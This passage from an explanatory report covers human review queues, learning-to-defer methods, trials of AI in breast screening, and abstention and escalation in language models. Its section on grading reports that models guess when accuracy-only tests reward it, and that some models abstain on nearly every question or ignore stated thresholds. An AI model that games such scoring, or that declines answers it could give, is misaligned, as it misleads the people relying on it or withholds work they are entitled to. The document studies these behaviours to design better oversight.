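The review queue should contain the cases below the threshold and the random audit sample of accepted cases. Reviewers could start with the lowest scores, but that isn't always the best use of their time. For a calibrated score p, a reviewer's error rate e on that kind of case and an error cost Cₑ, a review reduces the expected loss by (1 − p − e)Cₑ. Dividing this by the minutes a review takes gives each case a priority:

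| Complaint | Score | Cost of an error | Reviewer's error rate | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible safety fault | 0.88 | 100 | 4% | 6 | 1.33 |
| Ordinary billing dispute | 0.60 | 10 | 4% | 6 | 0.60 |
| Billing and delivery mixed together | 0.50 | 10 | 20% | 12 | 0.25 |

The complaint with the lowest score comes last, because it takes twice as long to read and the reviewer often gets such cases wrong too. On busy days the reviewer might never get to it, so the company also needs a maximum waiting time after which a complaint moves to the top.

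The reviewer should see the full complaint and, if possible, information the model didn't have, such as the customer's order history. It is harder to decide whether to show the model's label and score as well, and several experiments have addressed this question.

The reviewer's decision should take effect even when it contradicts the model. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, remain aware of the risk of over-reliance, and disregard or override its output. Under the Act's original text, this requirement takes effect in August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later dates, so companies should check which dates are in force.

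For each review, the log should record the reviewer's answer, the time taken and what the screen showed, along with the prediction, score and action. These entries can help show whether reviewers are checking the model's answers carefully. The model is wrong on a quarter of the withheld complaints, so careful reviewers should change about a quarter of the labels. If they change only 5%, they are probably approving the model's answers without much thought. The log can't show how often the reviewers themselves are wrong, but the company can estimate this by giving a random sample of reviewed complaints to a second person who doesn't see the first answer.

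### How much the reviewers can handle

Suppose the 10,000 complaints arrive over 20 working days, so that the system withholds 50 a day. One reviewer who takes 6 minutes per complaint and works on them for six hours can check 60 a day. That looks like enough, but complaints arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. If they arrive at random at an average rate of a per day, and the reviewer can handle c per day on average, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

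W = a / (c(c − a)).

The formula also assumes that review times vary a lot (technically, that they follow an exponential distribution). In working time, the waits are:

| Withheld per day | Share of capacity used | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 30 minutes |
| 55 | 92% | 66 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 2.9 hours |
| 60 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

If withheld complaints increase by 16%, from 50 to 58 a day, the wait becomes almost six times as long. Real queues can be worse because doubtful cases often arrive together, for example when the company launches a new service or someone floods the queue on purpose.

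If the company raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95, the system withholds 75 complaints a day. With one reviewer, the backlog grows by 15 a day and reaches 300 after 20 days, when a new complaint has to wait five days. A second reviewer would cut the average wait to about 4 minutes. But the higher threshold adds 500 reviews per 10,000 complaints, and based on the labelled cases, the model gets about 30 of those wrong. Reviewers with a 4% error rate would get about 20 wrong, so raising the threshold and hiring a second reviewer would remove about 10 errors per 10,000 complaints.

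The company could also withhold a fixed number of complaints each day, such as the 50 with the lowest scores. This keeps the workload steady but lets the risk vary. On a day with 80 doubtful complaints, the system would accept 30 that it would normally have withheld. The company should record these as accepted for lack of reviewer time, so it can later count the errors the shortage caused.

### Learning when to defer

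A fixed threshold treats all cases with the same score alike, even if the reviewer is much better at some of them. Suppose a warranty complaint and a technical complaint both have a score of 0.85, and reviewers get 98% of warranty complaints right but only 80% of technical ones. A threshold of 0.9 sends both to a reviewer, although the model is more likely than the reviewer to be right about the technical complaint. Learning-to-defer methods estimate how well both the model and the reviewer would do on a case, and send it to the reviewer only when the reviewer's advantage is large enough to justify the review.

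Some of these methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, which can change the classifier's predictions. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) leaves the classifier unchanged. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed it for medical AI that hospitals can't modify. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case.

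CoDoC aims for a weighted average of two measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. If sensitivity has a weight of w and specificity a weight of 1 − w, the best rule compares what the clinician would gain and lose at each score z. Where the AI would flag the patient, the advantage of deferring is

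(1 − w) · f(z, cleared | healthy) − w · f(z, cleared | diseased).

Here f(z, cleared | healthy) is how common it is among healthy people to have score z and a clinician who clears them, and the other term is the same for people with the disease. Where the AI would clear the patient, the advantage is

w · f(z, flagged | diseased) − (1 − w) · f(z, flagged | healthy).

CoDoC defers to a clinician when the advantage is positive. Suppose, in one range of scores where the AI flags patients, clinicians would correctly clear 3% of all healthy people and wrongly clear 0.5% of all people with the disease. With equal weights on sensitivity and specificity, the advantage is 0.015 − 0.0025 = 0.0125, so CoDoC defers. With a weight of 0.9 on sensitivity and 0.1 on specificity, the advantage is 0.003 − 0.0045 = −0.0015, so CoDoC keeps the AI's flag.

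A simpler method finds the two thresholds that would have worked best on past cases and defers any case that scores between them. When few of the past cases have disease, many pairs of thresholds do equally well, and the method has no good way to choose among them. CoDoC smooths the four distributions first, which gives definite boundaries. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost identically with plenty of data, but CoDoC did better on a set of American mammograms where the tuning data included only 26 cancers.

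Their largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in Britain, where two radiologists read each examination and a third may settle disagreements. They counted any cancer found within 39 months, which is why all the sensitivities are low:

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
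| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

When tuned for specificity, CoDoC would have recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and used 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1. In a separate analysis, CoDoC deferred to a single radiologist. It deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the AI did worse than the radiologist, even though it never received their ages.

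Deferral didn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that select people for a tuberculosis test from their chest X-rays. CoDoC improved the specificity of three systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points but didn't improve the two best ones. To check whether a better deferral rule could improve those two, they allowed up to ten separate ranges for deferral and fitted them directly to the test data. Even with that advantage, the best rule barely outperformed the AI alone. For these two systems, the score couldn't be used to pick out X-rays that the radiologists would read better. A company can run the same check on its own records before it hires reviewers.

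All these results come from simulations that used opinions clinicians had already given. The simulations assume that a radiologist who receives only the cases a machine has deferred will read them the same way as before.

### Breast screening and the difference between risk and confidence

The best evidence from real use comes from breast screening, but the scores in these studies measure the risk of cancer, not confidence in a label. If the risk score is a calibrated probability r, the confidence in "cancer" is r and the confidence in "normal" is 1 − r. An obvious tumor has a high risk and a high confidence, while a doubtful shadow has a middling risk and a low confidence. Sending the riskiest cases to more readers therefore differs from sending the least certain ones. Because cancer is rare, confidence in "normal" can also be high when the risk is well above average. If 6 women in 1,000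 have cancer, an examination with a 3% risk has five times the average risk, but the confidence in "normal" is still 0.97.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a design that does use confidence, which they call decision referral. It has two thresholds. The AI labels an examination normal if its score is below the lower one and suspicious if it is above the upper one, and it refers everything in between to a radiologist. They simulated this with past examinations from the German screening program. At two sites that had supplied no training data, the results were:

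| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly labelled normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, more examinations labelled normal | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, fewer labelled normal and more labelled suspicious | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the combined system, at its main setting, was better on both. This is good evidence that the AI's confidence identified cases it could read well. However, the simulation treated the AI's confident answers as final, and the data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study couldn't count cancers that both the radiologists and the AI would have missed. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

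### PRAIM and its safety net

The German study PRAIM tested a version of this design in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination independently. If either found it suspicious, both met with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman.

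The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it used what Eisemann and colleagues call a safety net. The radiologist first read the images without help. If the radiologist found nothing suspicious, the software raised an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. It gave no prediction for the remaining examinations.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 examinations qualified for the safety net. In 2,233 of these, a radiologist had seen nothing suspicious and received the alert. The radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only later follow-up can show how many of those women had cancer. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

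After adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were slightly lower, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Many of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so some of these women may have received treatment they didn't need.

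The adjustment matters because the study wasn't randomized. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag in their list before choosing which software to use. Some read the tagged examinations with the AI software and the rest with another program, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this imbalance by weighting the cases. Several checks gave similar results, but a weighted comparison is still weaker evidence than a randomized one.

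They also calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group and recalls 15% lower. Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, 20 were in tagged examinations and would have been missed. The calculation can't include cancers that the radiologists also missed.

### Trials that allocate readers by risk

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and its analyses include 105,915 of them. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

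Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported that screening detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The AI group had 1,110 recalls and the control group had 1,027, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

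Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so the number of interval cancers is a more direct test of whether screening has improved than the number of cancers found. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's aim of showing that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, but it did not show that the rate was lower. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

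A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy in which nobody reads the low-risk examinations. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the trial in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarizes the results. The trial compared this strategy with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. The AI labelled examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy reduced the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768.

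The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading, but it raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%, which exceeded the trial's limit for an acceptable increase. It missed 24 cancers that standard reading found. Of these, 11 were among the 19,917 examinations that the strategy left without a human reading, or about one in 1,800 of those examinations. Every woman also had the standard reading, so nobody went without a human reading, but the trial couldn't measure interval cancers under the AI strategy. ScreenPoint Medical states in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) that neither the American clearance nor the European certificate for its software covers this use.

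| Study | What the score decides | Cancers found per 1,000, AI and standard | Recalls per 1,000, AI and standard | Interval cancers per 1,000, AI and standard | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Whether to show a tag or an alert | 6.7 and 5.7 | 37.4 and 38.3 | Follow-up still to come | Same number, but faster for tagged cases |
| MASAI | One reader or two | 6.4 and 5.0 | 20.9 and 19.4 | 1.55 and 1.76 | 44.2% fewer |
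| Córdoba | No reader or two | 7.3 and 6.3 | 55 and 48 | Not measurable | 63.6% fewer |

These studies show that a screening program can use an AI's score to allocate radiologists' time and still find at least as many cancers. They give less direct support for sending people the cases where the AI is least confident. MASAI and Córdoba assigned readers by risk rather than confidence, so even a mammogram with an obvious tumor went to two people. PRAIM came closest to deferring by confidence, because its software withheld predictions when scores fell in the uncertain middle range, but radiologists read the other examinations as well. In all three studies the software also marked suspicious areas, which may explain much of the increase in detection. None of them compared deferral by confidence with another way of choosing the same number of cases.

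The threshold matters as much as the general design. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports simulations in which one threshold would have cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine double reading had found. A more cautious threshold would have cut the workload by 37% and missed none of those cancers.

A change in the software or the images can also change which cases a threshold sends to a second reader. In Norwegian screening data, the software version used in MASAI gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, about half as many of those cancers would go to a single reader after the update. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British screening services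 tried Google's system at 12 sites, the threshold needed recalibration because the new images differed too much from the earlier ones.

### What to show the reviewer

The simulations assume that reviewers work in the same way whatever the screen tells them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Participants had to decide whether each picture contained an animal, which can be hard when the animal is distant or camouflaged. Each participant judged 80 pictures that the AI had deferred, 20 with each of four messages:

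| Message | Does it reveal the deferral? | Does it reveal the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| No message | No | No |
| "AI model deferred" | Yes | No |
| "AI model predicts no animal present" | No | Yes |
| "AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present" | Yes | Yes |

People answered significantly more accurately when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that an AI's prediction can do harm when the picture is ambiguous. Telling people that the AI has deferred may also encourage them to look more carefully.

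The choice of pictures probably made showing the prediction look less helpful, because Bondi and colleagues balanced the set so that the AI was wrong about half of them. In the complaint example, the model is right about 75% of the withheld cases, so its label is more informative. Suppose reviewers who don't see the label get 4% of all cases wrong. Reviewers who see it get only 1% wrong when the model is right, but they accept its answer in 20% of the cases where it is wrong. Of the 1,000 withheld complaints, reviewers would get about 58 wrong with the label and 40 without it. Showing the label would reduce errors only if reviewers followed the model in fewer than 13% of the cases where it was wrong.

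Telling reviewers that a model has deferred can also have side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians made decisions with an AI that could show some of its predictions about a case and hide others. Hiding unreliable predictions partly offset the harm that inaccurate AI did to treatment decisions. But clinicians who knew that the AI had abstained made significantly more false-negative errors, overlooking something that was present. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to find. A message such as "The AI could not tell whether this condition is present" might prevent that misunderstanding, but this needs testing.

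People shown the score may also misinterpret it. Bondi and colleagues cite research in which people interpreted uncertainty estimates unreliably, and they suggest that people without training in statistics may find a simple category such as "deferred" easier to understand.

PRAIM's safety net offers a compromise, because the radiologist gives an independent opinion before seeing the AI's. The complaint company could likewise have the reviewer choose a department first, and show the model's label only if the two disagreed. Suppose the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's. The model would have the right label for about 30 of the reviewer's 40 errors, so a second look could correct them. But the reviewer would also see the model's label in about 240 cases where the reviewer was right and the model was wrong. If the reviewer gave in to the model in more than one in eight of those,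 the second look would add more errors than it corrected. A second look also takes time. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 99 seconds for examinations that met the condition for the safety net, compared with 30 seconds for those without a tag or an alert.

The company can compare the displays by assigning one at random to each withheld complaint and having a second person determine the right answer. It should report the reviewers' error rates separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, because an average could hide over-reliance on the model. Detecting a difference between error rates of 4% and 6% would take about 1,900 complaints per display, so comparing two displays would take about 76 working days at 50 reviews a day.

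## Abstention and escalation with language models

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can reply that it doesn't know. A company can therefore tell the model in the prompt to abstain when unsure, or have it always answer and use separate code to withhold answers with low confidence scores. The prompt instruction is easier to set up because it needs no scores or labelled cases. But a reply of "I don't know" contains no prediction, so the company can't check how often the withheld answers would have been right. Withholding answers in code keeps every prediction on record and lets the company change the score threshold without running the model again.

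### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Language models often guess when they should abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute this partly to the tests that developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who select models by accuracy will favor models that guess.

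Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40, and the other guesses and gets 8 of them right:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Score of the model that abstains | Score of the model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 60 | 68 |
| 1 point | 60 | 36 |
| 3 points | 60 | −28 |

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the argument, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes.

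Their remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L, a model with a probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)L points from answering. This is positive when

p > L / (1 + L) = t.

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. This is Chow's rule written as a test score. The prompt can also state the rule as a reward for abstaining, and 75% credit gives the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

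Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated in the prompt, it improved the score of every model at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the method picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

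All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. However, without the extra method, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so it would have done better by abstaining on every question.

### When the stated threshold has little effect

More abstention doesn't necessarily mean that a model is following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and from PopQA, whose questions cover both popular and obscure subjects. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, while others added a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The average abstention rates were:

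| Threshold stated in the prompt | Without the abstention line | With the abstention line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

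Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

If a model applies the rule and its estimate of its chance of being right doesn't depend on the stated threshold, raising the threshold should never turn its abstention on a question into an answer. Without the abstention line, the models switched from abstaining to answering as the threshold rose on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one of them did so on 40%. The threshold might itself have changed some models' estimates, so not every switch is necessarily a failure to apply the rule.

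The models might also have failed because they couldn't estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. To test this, Moon gave them that probability, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but the stated threshold still had little effect when they had to judge their own answers.

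These results may not apply to the strongest models, since the four that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold. But even a large model can respond badly, as in a study Moon cites where GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Unanswerable questions, such as those in AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), test a different ability. If nobody has recorded a person's birthday, a model asked for it should abstain whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. A model could do this well and still fail to follow the stated threshold on questions that have answers.

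Reasoning doesn't remove the problem, since the four frontier models that scored below zero at the higher penalties were all reasoning models. Abstentions can also be hard to count. For one open reasoning model, RL-Zero General, Moon found that a language model used as a grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found only 1%. A company that relies on a prompt should therefore require a fixed reply such as "I abstain", so that its software doesn't mistake a vague refusal for an answer.

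### Applying the threshold outside the model

Moon also had the models answer every question, and used a program to withhold the answers with low scores. The score was P(True), the model's own probability that its answer is true. Moon recalibrated it with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls as the score rises. In the table, a right answer earns 1 point, an error 0, and an abstention the threshold itself. The last column compares each arrangement with abstaining on every question:

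| Threshold | Arrangement | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted answers | Points gained per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Abstention line | 7% | 82% | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | Threshold in code | 46% | 71% | 9.2 |
| 0.75 | Abstention line | 9% | 84% | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | Threshold in code | 17% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | Abstention line | 8% | 81% | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | Threshold in code | 4% | 89% | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the program did much better than the models with the abstention line, mainly because it accepted far more answers. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth accepting at that threshold, but those models declined nearly everything. At 0.75, the difference could be due to chance, and at 0.9 it was small.

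These gains depended on recalibrating the score with labelled questions from the same two collections. When Moon recalibrated it only on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, the program accepted 29% of answers. It scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question, and 7.1 points per 100 questions below the abstention line. The same P(True) probably meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. When the score was recalibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the program was too cautious, but at a threshold of 0.5 it still beat the abstention line by 10.4 points.

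Moon varied the number of labelled questions used to recalibrate the confidence score of one model, OLMo 3 7B. With a penalty of 3 for each error, the average score per question was −0.89 without recalibration, −0.04 with 100 labels, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with 2,540. In this case, about 200 labels were enough to do better than abstaining on every question.

Another option is to train the model to follow the stated threshold, but this is fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training with four thresholds, the model correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding a request for a short reply raised the share it answered at 0.75 to 93%. A threshold in code can't fail in this way, because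 a change in wording can affect the score but not the rule.

### Typed decision models

Confidence scores are awkward to get from a language model that writes free text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes models that return only probabilities instead. The caller sends some text or data, one or more questions about it, and the permitted answers to each question, and the model returns a probability for each answer. For example, a company could send a complaint and ask which department should handle it. The model would give each department a probability, as an ordinary classifier does, but the company could add a department by changing the request, without retraining the model.

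TypeSafe released the first widely studied model of this type, Jev, on 15 September 2026. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. TypeSafe hasn't published how it works. Jev's probabilities have only two decimal places, so a company can't set a threshold between 0.99 and 1, even if thousands of cases score exactly 1.

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers posted within nine days of the release. They found clear savings in time and money but no evidence that the new interface makes predictions more accurate. The few studies that made a close comparison got about the same accuracy by reading each option's probability from an ordinary language model. A company that already has access to token probabilities may therefore not need a special model.

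The names of the options can also distort the probabilities. In one study, swapping the names "yes" and "no" without changing the definitions lowered the AUROC between the two classes from 0.815 to 0.581. A company should therefore retest its threshold whenever it renames an option.

### A cascade from Jev to GPT-6

A cascade uses a cheap model for every case and escalates the doubtful ones to a stronger model. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested a cascade for comparing answers written by language models, with Jev as the first stage and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the second. Most of the tests involved deciding which of two answers was better.

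Jev cost about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 about $12. Their median response times were 0.15 and 1.89 seconds, respectively. On the 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of mostly ordinary comparisons, both models agreed with the benchmark's label 92.5% of the time. On JudgeBench, which contains harder questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, Jev scored 78.6% and GPT-6 93.1%. Jev did worse when it had to work out the verdict than when it could find it in the text.

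The order of the two answers can affect the verdict, so the cascade had Jev judge each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Suppose Jev gives answer A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.80 when B comes first. The average is 0.875, so with a threshold of 0.9 the cascade would send the pair to GPT-6. GPT-6 judged escalated pairs without seeing Jev's verdict.

Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 using 96 labelled pairs and then froze it. On 1,610 new pairs, the results were:

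| Pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| All (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31% | 41% |

Over all pairs, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.7), at 41% of the cost. This percentage is higher than the share of pairs escalated to GPT-6 because those pairs cost more than average to judge.

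A cascade can be more accurate than its stronger model if the cheaper model is right on some accepted cases that the stronger one would get wrong. However, the small gain in accuracy is less well established than the large saving, because some of the gain may come from faulty labels. All of it came from RewardBench. A member of the team checked disputed items in a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. Of the 29 pairs on which the two models disagreed, the checker sided with GPT-6 on 17 and Jev on 5.

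### Choosing a threshold from about 100 labels

The frozen threshold worked for GPT-6, but the same method failed when the second stage was GPT-5.6 Sol, a cheaper model from the same company. The lowest threshold that lost no more than 2 points on the 96 labelled pairs was 0.7, so the method used that. At this threshold, the cascade was 4.8 points less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol alone on JudgeBench, which had supplied only 32 of the 96 pairs.

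Li and colleagues therefore recommend a rule that allows for chance. For each labelled case i and each possible threshold, dᵢ is 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only the stronger model is right, and 0 otherwise. The company chooses the lowest threshold for which

d̄ − 1.645 · s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where d̄ is the average of these values, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of cases. The left-hand side is an approximate 95% lower bound on the change in accuracy.

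Suppose a company has 100 labelled cases, and at a threshold of 0.9 the cascade gets two wrong that the stronger model gets right, and none right that the stronger model gets wrong. The average difference is −0.02, which would pass a rule based only on the average. But the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the lower bound on the average is about −0.043 and the threshold fails. With only one such loss, the threshold would still fail unless the cascade got at least two cases right that the stronger model got wrong.

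In repeated simulations, choosing the threshold by the average alone lost more than 2 points in 40% to 50% of trials. The lower-bound rule reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels, and to 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench each had their own threshold. The rule still isn't a strict guarantee, because if the cascade and the stronger model do equally well on all 100 cases, the formula gives a bound of 0 even though the true loss could be as high as 3 points.

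Li and colleagues then tested the whole procedure live on two new sets of pairs on which Jev was weak. Using 100 labelled pairs from each set, the rule set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. On the remaining 570 pairs, the cascade and GPT-6 were both 90.2% accurate, while Jev alone was 76.1% accurate. The cascade escalated 74% of pairs and cost 75.5% as much as GPT-6. Because the first stage was weaker, the rule set higher thresholds, which raised the cost instead of letting through more errors. The older threshold of 0.9 would have reduced the cost to 62% but lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point.

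The confidence score was less useful on style-adversarial pairs, in which the wrong answer has a more elaborate style than the right one. On such pairs from another benchmark, RM-Bench, the AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had the same style. Among pairs with a confidence score from 0.90 to 0.95, Jev was wrong on 17% of the style-adversarial ones and 5% of the others. To match GPT-6 on the style-adversarial pairs, the cascade needed a threshold of 0.99, which escalated 76% of them. When Jev judged long free-text answers without any reference material, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so no threshold could help.

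### Offering the model a way to hand off

With a typed decision model, the company could also add "pass this to a stronger model" to the list of options. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Can't Jev Decide?* on 738 decisions from existing benchmarks, including questions about medical research, requests from bank customers, and problems involving policies and dates. Jev got 40 of them wrong. When given the option to hand off, it did so for 1.6% of all decisions, including only 3 of the 40 it had got wrong. It handed off none of the 29 errors it had made on the hardest set.

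Jev's confidence score nevertheless separated its right decisions from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When a program used this score to withhold as many decisions as Jev had handed off, 95.5% of the rest were right, compared with 94.5% when Jev chose which ones to hand off. One possible reason is that the model hands off a decision only when that option scores higher than every answer. If a model gives 0.45 to billing, 0.40 to handing off and 0.15 to delivery, the system accepts "billing", although a threshold of 0.9 would have withheld it.

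Training can make the option to hand off questions more useful. For each of three open models similar to Jev, Yang and colleagues split the training data into halves, trained a model on each half, and had it answer the questions in the other half. They then trained a final model to hand off the questions that these models had got wrong. For Kev-4B, this raised the share of errors handed off from 23% to 47%. However, a threshold on the score of the model without this training did better when it withheld the same share of decisions: 93.6% of the remaining decisions were right, compared with 92.1% for the model trained to hand off.

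The trained option had an advantage when the company had no labels from the new task. Yang and colleagues set thresholds on two sources of questions and applied them to a third, aiming to withhold as many decisions as the trained option did. For two of the models, the thresholds withheld between 9% and 32% of decisions instead of the intended 15% or so. The third model's threshold was below 0.5, the lowest score possible with two answers, so it withheld nothing on a set of yes-or-no medical questions. It caught 2% of the errors there, while the trained option caught 71%. Neither method helped much when the error came from an outdated summary in the input.

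In the experiments with prompts and hand-off options, too, a model may have useful information about whether it is right but use it poorly when deciding whether to abstain. Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence follows its willingness to commit more closely than its correctness, which is another reason to keep the score separate from the decision.

### When both models make the same errors

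Even if a threshold finds the doubtful cases, escalation helps only if the second model can get them right. Suppose the complaint company sends its 1,000 withheld complaints to a stronger model that is wrong on 300 of all 10,000 complaints, or 3%. The number of errors that remain depends on where those 300 fall:

| Errors among 10,000 complaints | If the models' errors are independent | If the stronger model repeats 60% of the sorter's errors |
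|---|---|---|
| Sorter alone | 430 | 430 |
| Stronger model alone | 300 | 300 |
| Confident errors of the sorter | 180 | 180 |
| Errors of the stronger model on withheld complaints | 30 | 162 |
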